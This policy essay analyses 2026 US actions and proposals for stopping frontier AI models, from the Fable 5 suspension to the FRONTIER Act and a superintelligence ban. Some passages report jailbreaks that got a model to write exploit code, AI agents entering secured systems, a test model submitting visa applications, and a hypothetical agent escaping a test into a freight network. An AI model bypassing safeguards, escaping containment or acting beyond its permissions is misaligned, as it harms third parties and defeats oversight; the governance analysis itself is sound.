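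OpenAI's compliance was formally voluntary, as the company said (Fortune, 2026), but two weeks earlier Lutnick had shown what he could do to a company that released first. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's process (S&P Global, 2026). The arrangement worked much like a licence, but with no published standard and no right of appeal. Altman said he did not mind extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. His complaint is fair, since an official who picks customers can favour political friends.

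### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later Lutnick sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the requirement covered the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

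The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Sacks said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model it tested, including several less capable ones, could write the same code. If so, attackers lost little when Fable became unavailable. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, although it also says that government testers agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

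Ordinary users lost more. A writer at ServeTheHome had to stop a software project because Anthropic's older models were much less accurate at it. Critics cited in NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) argued that the shutdown gave Chinese developers time to catch up. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more requests that are harmless.

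Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence. The Commerce Department had often sent such letters about chips, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this one's breadth unprecedented. Kessler said that other departments had not reviewed it and did not need to.

The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries but applied to foreigners everywhere, and doubts that answering a foreigner's question exports anything. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) finds the legal framework plausible on its face, but notes that export controls had not traditionally covered remote access, which is why the House passed a bill in January to extend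 them. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write standards and a process for switching models off. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under such a law.

### When a delay is worth its cost

A simple rule is to stop work when the probability of a disaster times the loss it would cause exceeds the cost of delay. Suppose a delay would cost $10 billion and a disaster $10 trillion. The threshold is then $10 billion ÷ $10 trillion, or 0.1%. If the chance of disaster is 0.3%, the expected loss is $30 billion, so the work should stop.

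The chance of disaster at which work should stop depends on whose losses are counted. A developer worth $1 trillion that considered only its own money would stop at a 1% chance, because it cannot lose more than it is worth. At 0.3% it would carry on, although everyone else would want it to stop. Someone other than the developer therefore needs the power to stop the work.

The rule also assumes that the delay removes the whole danger. If three months of extra work would remove only a fifth of a 0.3% risk, the benefit is 0.06% of $10 trillion, or $6 billion, which is less than the delay costs. By the same reasoning, withdrawing Fable achieved little if attackers could get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic has proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways to get round a model's safeguards. The scale would measure how much more a jailbreak lets someone do than existing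 tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find.

The formula works poorly for extinction because nobody can put a credible dollar value on it. If each of eight billion lives counted as $1 million, the loss would be $8,000 trillion and the threshold would be about one in 800,000. Counting future generations would lower the threshold further, until even the faintest suspicion justified any delay. But a long delay can also lead to deaths, by postponing a medical discovery or letting a careless rival take the lead. When both sides of the comparison include enormous and uncertain losses, the result depends mostly on the values somebody chose to enter.

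Unknown probabilities cause a different problem. Suppose one group of experts puts the chance of a $10 trillion disaster at 0.01% and another puts it at 1%. The expected losses are $1 billion and $100 billion, so under the formula the work should continue if the first group is right and stop if the second is. Averaging the estimates gives about 0.5%, which is high enough to stop the work, but nearly all of that average comes from the more alarmed group's estimate.

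A regulator could avoid some of these arguments by agreeing in advance on events that stop the work regardless of anyone's estimate. Good first choices would be an agent disabling its monitoring or reaching the internet from a sealed test.

### One approval or two

Reviewers sometimes approve dangerous models and block safe ones. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly blocks 10% of safe ones. If a release needs approval from two independent reviewers, a dangerous model gets through only when both miss it, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. Both approve a safe model 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so they wrongly block 19% of safe models.

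Whether the second reviewer is worthwhile depends on how common and how harmful dangerous models are. Suppose 10 of every 100 models are dangerous. One reviewer would let through two of them and block nine safe models. Two reviewers would let through 0.4 on average and block about 17 safe models. The second reviewer therefore stops 1.6 more dangerous models and blocks 8.1 more safe ones. If each wrongly blocked model costs $10 billion, the second reviewer adds $81 billion in costs, which is justified only if the average dangerous release would do more than about $50 billion of damage. A second reviewer is clearly worthwhile for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but not for a minor update to a writing assistant.

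A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses 20% of dangerous models. If their errors are independent, together they will miss 4%. If 10% of dangerous models get past both because the reviewers rely on the same tests, and their other errors are independent, together they will miss about 11%. If all their errors are identical, they will miss 20%, and the second reviewer will add nothing. One reviewer should therefore test the model while the other examines logs of how it behaved when the developer's staff used it.

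If two people must agree before work stops, they would wrongly block only 1% of safe models but miss 36% of dangerous ones. One person should be able to stop training or internal use, and two people should have to approve a restart. When a model is already in wide use, one official could suspend it for a few days, but a second official from another department should have to confirm a longer suspension.

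### An off switch for every country

A national regulator can stop only the developers it governs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, wants countries to build the means to stop dangerous AI work anywhere. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call the technical, legal and institutional ability to stop an "off switch", and the decision to use it a halt. They think extinction is the default outcome if companies build superintelligence soon, and that learning to build it safely might take decades. But they argue that people who doubt this should still want the off switch, because it would also help against terrorism and other threats.

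MIRI's *Summary* suggests that an AI disaster could persuade governments to agree on a short pause, giving them time to prepare a long moratorium. A survivable disaster may not come first, so governments might have to act without one. They would track advanced chips, restrict the publication of methods that make superintelligence cheaper to develop, and steer leading researchers into safer work. Narrow AI systems for medicine and biology could continue.

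Preparing before there is agreement to act has worked elsewhere. Chatham House, a British policy institute, gives the example of hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases. A full draft agreement to reduce them existed years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. But preparing an off switch is harder than drafting a treaty, because it requires inspectors and controls on chips that would affect companies immediately.

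Enforcement would also get harder with time. Advanced chips are convenient to track while few companies can make them, but MIRI concedes that this would change if the supply chain expanded first. Better methods also reduce the number of chips a dangerous run needs. If a run needs 100,000 chips today and the number halves every year, it will need about 3,000 after five years and about 100 after ten. A moratorium lasting decades would require monitoring computers in ordinary universities and offices, or suppressing research very effectively.

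Rival governments would have a strong reason to cheat, since one that secretly continued could gain a decisive lead. MIRI would let the United States pause alone at first if it was confident that other countries' systems were not yet a threat, which would take very good intelligence about Chinese projects. The case for accepting these difficulties depends heavily on MIRI's belief that extinction is the likely alternative. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% might want the off switch but not a halt lasting decades.

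Whoever controls the switch could abuse it by stopping opponents' work while allowing their own. Barnett and Scher rate the risk that their own plan locks in a bad regime as medium, and its risks of war, misuse and loss of control as low. MIRI, which also favours the plan, describes the lock-in risk as relatively low if many countries build the switch together.

The suspension of Fable is a small example of why people worry. The government acted against a company that was already suing it, and Hegseth publicly celebrated. The later limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that the concern about hacking was genuine, but the order came in a private letter, so outsiders had little evidence to judge it by.

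### Ending an emergency

Chatham House recommends emergency powers that take effect only under conditions defined in advance, allow temporary restrictions, and remain subject to judicial oversight and strict transparency. Legislators can limit such powers by requiring an expiry date, a court hearing or a vote.

An expiry date ends an emergency order even if nobody challenges the government. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, emergency regulations lapse after 30 days at most, though ministers can make new ones. With AI, the danger is that a ban could lapse while the model is still unsafe. The law should therefore require the regulator to justify the ban under its ordinary rules before the emergency order expires.

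Judges can protect an unpopular company that legislators would not defend, but they are often slow. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful 55 days later. That is fast for a court, but almost three times as long as Fable was unavailable. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the Fable order on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. An AI law could require a hearing within a week, closed if necessary, and give the judge an independent technical adviser and a written standard to apply.

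Requiring legislators to renew a long halt gives it more democratic authority, but it matters whether the halt ends or continues if they do not act. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an American president can renew an emergency every year, and Congress needs a new law to end it. In 2019 both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency over building a border wall, but he vetoed the measure and Congress could not override him. President Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran was still in force more than 45 years later.

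Lawmakers could reverse the default, so that a halt ends unless they vote to continue it. That suits a general halt on frontier training, which would affect the whole economy and might last for years. It is a poor way to decide about a single model, because the developer could get a dangerous product back on sale by persuading a few legislators to delay the vote. For a single model, a short emergency order followed by a court hearing would be safer.

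## Testing the proposals before the US government

In June 2026 the US government stopped two of Anthropic's models with a private letter and held back one of OpenAI's with a request. Since then the White House, members of Congress and Anthropic's chief executive have proposed more regular arrangements. The main proposals are a voluntary accord with a federal task force, a bipartisan bill called the FRONTIER Act, Dario Amodei's outline for a law, and a bill to ban superintelligence.

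### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The one-page accord has four layers of control, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Each company monitors its models during training and use, partly to prevent them from hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes faults. An outside auditor assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the team and the auditor.

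Companies could begin all this now, without waiting for Congress, and can adapt their methods as models change. That appeals to Trump, who regards the industry as critical to global competition and the stock market, according to the Associated Press. The auditor's direct access to the board is also useful, because OpenAI's leaders did not know in July what some of their staff had seen.

But a company that ignores its auditor faces no penalty. The voluntary safety commitments that President Biden obtained from a similar group of companies in 2023 did not prevent the break-ins of 2026. Amodei welcomed the accord, but InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his warning that one company breaking its promises could endanger the public. The accord suggests only that it may make sense "over time" to turn its steps into law.

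The Super Intelligence Force is meant to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the force adopted its charter on 15 October. Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate late warnings, but they discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting.

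These officials' other jobs conflict with this one. Michael's department buys the models, and he wrote the memo that justified excluding Anthropic from military work. Ferguson's agency is investigating several of the companies. A developer that reports a hack is therefore informing a customer and a potential opponent in court. The officials' other jobs might make the force better informed, but a developer's lawyers will probably advise their client to report as little as possible.

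### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, are the lead sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. Obernolte's office presents the bill as a single national standard that covers only the few companies building the most powerful models and leaves start-ups alone.

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, places more duties on larger developers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending above $10 billion must retain a licensed verifier to judge whether its precautions, including those for internal use, are good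 enough.

A verifier who can call a developer's framework inadequate is an improvement on Illinois's auditors, who mostly check whether the developer has followed its own framework. The verifier reports at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, and officials can see the evidence without redactions. The developer still hires the verifier, but the verifier can lose its licence if a model it passed proves inadequately protected, unless it reported the fault and the developer failed to act.

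The bill's standard is weak because it accepts a developer's precautions if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For example, a hypothetical model with $50 billion in expected benefits and a 0.3% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster would pass, because its expected harm is $30 billion. It would pass even if a $1 billion safeguard could halve the risk. The bill also penalises a developer for refusing an assessment but sets no specific penalty for leaving a known fault in place, although later regulations could require repairs.

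The commerce secretary could suspend a model's training, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Such a risk is a present or impending danger that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out an attack or crime unsupervised, or evading control. The definition could exclude a chief executive using an obedient model to seize power, or a gradual loss of control with no single incident.

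A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to decide. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new one. Wilful violators could face ten years in prison.

These rules are much better than the letter that stopped Fable 5, because the government would have to give reasons and set an end date. But courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order followed. Fable was unavailable for 19 days, so the episode could have ended before the secretary had to decide anything. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gave another reason, such as ordinary export control, might still avoid the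 procedure.

Under the bill, one politician, the commerce secretary, would have the power to order a stop. A new under secretary for AI security would write the rules and license the verifiers, but the commerce secretary would appoint this official and could overrule any advice. The Commerce Department also promotes American business, so the bill would recreate part of the conflict of interest that Congress removed when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission.

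The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says the bill aims to override state safety laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois. States could still enforce general laws, so California's nuisance claim against OpenAI would probably survive. State attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue for penalties.

### Amodei's outline

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks the chance of an AI disaster depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, and is not fixed. He opposes a pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead, but he wants developers to slow down enough to work safely.

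Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out Amodei's five principles for a law. Developers would assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company, much as supervisors do at banks. A qualified agency would set capability limits that models could exceed only with matching improvements in safety, though Amodei proposes no figures. The law would leave companies liable for harm and let states impose stricter rules.

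His most unusual proposal is a speed limit. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days, or longer if the agency decided, before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Safety work would be exempt. Suppose a developer uses each model to build the next, and the work takes 180 days. A 60-day wait would modestly lengthen the cycle, to 240 days. If AI later cut the work to ten days, the developer could produce about 36 generations a year without the wait but about five with it.

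Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, still thinks the waits are too short. According to Common Dreams, he told TechCrunch that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. He is right that five generations a year would be very fast. A developer could also avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of them "much more capable" than the last, or keep working with its older model during the wait. Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of only 14 days.

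Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue, more basically, that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so regulators who judge models one at a time will end up approving dangerous work. This is a serious problem for every design that relies on tests. It is less serious for the waiting period, which would apply to any large advance in capability, whether or not tests had found a danger.

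In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports the call for audited risk assessments but asks who would audit them and how the tests would have any force. He also complains that developers have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised. A law could specify that access, but Amodei's outline is not yet a bill. Charlie Bullock of LawAI suggests that somebody write the strong bill Amodei describes, so that Anthropic would have to say publicly whether it supports the bill.

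### The Casar and Sanders bill

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. It would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building a model and get approval before releasing it to the public. The department would work with the State Department towards international bans.

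Sanders argues that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build more advanced products. Casar adds that no other industry sets its rules by its own tolerance for risk. He says the pause would not cover all AI and that he still hopes for medical breakthroughs. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wants a more measured approach.

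The scope of the ban depends on how superintelligence is defined. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists among the criteria the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission, and to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. OpenAI's agents entered secured systems in July, so the ban could cover models that people already use if meeting one criterion is enough. If a model must meet all of them, developers could build much more capable models before the ban applied.

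The pause also has a political weakness. The president can normally fire the head of a federal department at will, so under the current administration an official Trump chose would write the rules that end the pause. That official could write weak rules to end it quickly, or a later one could prolong it by not writing any rules.

An independent commission would give the president less control over these decisions. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed proposes an independent AI safety agency, along with a ban on superintelligence. The NRC, which regulates nuclear power, is an obvious model because its five commissioners serve fixed five-year terms, but copying its structure would not be enough to keep a president from interfering. In June 2025, Trump dismissed one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson, before his term ended.

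### Answers and silences

| Question | Accord and Force | FRONTIER Act | Amodei's outline | Casar and Sanders bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers to whom? | Staff and auditors to the board; companies informally to the Force | Developers to the Commerce Department, the attorney general and states that opt in | Developers to regulators and the courts | Developers to a new department |
| Which roles does one body combine? | The Force's leaders also buy models and investigate developers | Commerce also promotes business | Depends on the agency | One department writes the rules and approves models |
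| Who owns the developer? | No change | No change, but large owners must be disclosed | No change | No change; Sanders's stock tax is a separate bill |
| Who sets military terms? | None reported | Nobody; lawful federal activity is exempt | Not among the five principles | None reported |
| What are the infrastructure duties? | None reported | None, but an order can spare some users | Not among the five principles | None reported |
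| Who inspects? | An outside auditor | A licensed verifier the developer hires | Agencies or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | The department |
| Who can stop the work? | The company | The commerce secretary, for imminent catastrophe | Regulators, for unacceptable risk | The department; the law itself imposes a pause and a ban |

The proposals' most serious omission is terms for military use. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon had already shown that a contract is a poor place to settle those terms, and the FRONTIER Act's exemption would keep its verifiers from examining much of that use. The omission of ownership matters less, because a regulator can restrain a private company without owning it. The proposals also give little attention to companies that combine commercial roles. *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*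 (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Pramila Jayapal would make Amazon choose between its cloud business and its AI systems.

### A break-in on a Friday night

Suppose a developer is testing how well a model can hack. On a Friday night, an agent running on the model escapes from the test and enters a freight company's network, and an on-call engineer sees an alert. Four hundred hospitals use the same model, and the Pentagon runs a copy on a classified network.

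Under the accord, the developer's monitoring should catch the intrusion, and its internal team should fix the fault. If the engineer dismisses the alert, as OpenAI's staff did in June, the auditor may not find the intrusion for months. If the engineer reports the alert, the company decides whether to stop the test. It can also warn the government through Michael's system, once that exists. Michael would then have to judge a fault in a model his own department was using. The hospitals would depend on the company to warn them.

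Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have 72 hours to report once it had good reason to believe it had lost control of the model. Loss of control is reportable under the bill even if it causes no injury or damage, so the bill would cover this case more clearly than Illinois's law does. But the report would be confidential, and nobody would be required to tell the freight company. The under secretary could order an immediate assessment. The commerce secretary could stop the test only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, which would be difficult if the agent had merely copied some shipping records.

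If the secretary made that finding, the order could stop the test and let the hospitals continue, because it can apply to particular users or purposes. The Pentagon could probably keep running its copy too. Letting both continue would be reasonable if the problem was in how the test was isolated, but dangerous if it was in the weights, which all three share.

Amodei's outline offers the best chance of preventing the break-in or noticing it early. The developer would have had to assess the model before using it internally, and an embedded evaluator might have asked why the test could reach the internet. The regulator could stop internal use for an unacceptable risk without showing that a catastrophe was imminent. But the evaluator would need to see the alerts and be able to reach someone at the regulator on a Friday night. The freight company could sue, since obeying the new rules would not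 protect the developer from liability. Someone would still have to decide what happened to the hospitals and the military copy.

The Casar and Sanders bill might have stopped the developer from building the model, because no new frontier models would be built while its pause was in force. Once the pause ended, the department would have seen a plan before development started, but the developer would have needed its approval only before public release. After the break-in, the model's ability to enter a secured system could count towards classifying it as superintelligence. A ban would remove the danger most completely but might take the model away from 400 hospitals at once, so the department would need a plan to replace it.

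None of the designs would reliably protect the hospitals. A short addition to any of them could require a tested fallback, and require that critical customers be warned within hours of a serious incident. The military copy needs a separate rule. For example, an inspector with security clearance could check whether it had the same fault, and a named defence official could have 24 hours to switch it off or justify in writing why it should stay on.

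### A new Congress and an old veto

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives their majorities as at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress.

The majorities are large but not large enough to override a veto by Trump. An override takes two-thirds of each house, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat agreed, supporters would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Most bills also need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to help before a bill reached the president.

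The FRONTIER Act has the best chance of attracting them, because its lead sponsor is a Republican and it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees in July, with no further action recorded as of early September. Any bill that has not passed by early January expires and must be reintroduced. Trump would almost certainly veto the ban on superintelligence, because he describes AI as a race that the United States must win.

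Democrats also disagree about who should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because they want to keep their own authority. The bills also conflict over who should hold emergency powers. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents, whereas the FRONTIER Act reserves action against imminent catastrophe for the commerce secretary. Congress would have to choose one secretary or write a rule for when the two disagree.

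Pressure for a deal may come from the states. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have taken full control of six more states, so developers could soon face many more state laws. That prospect gives developers a reason to accept federal rules that override state laws, as the FRONTIER Act's would. Amodei opposes most such overrides, and the public could end up with less protection if Congress replaced state laws with a weak federal one.

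Trump's own position may become clearer when the force reports. Counting 120 days from the adoption of its charter gives a deadline of 12 February 2027, about six weeks after the new Congress meets.
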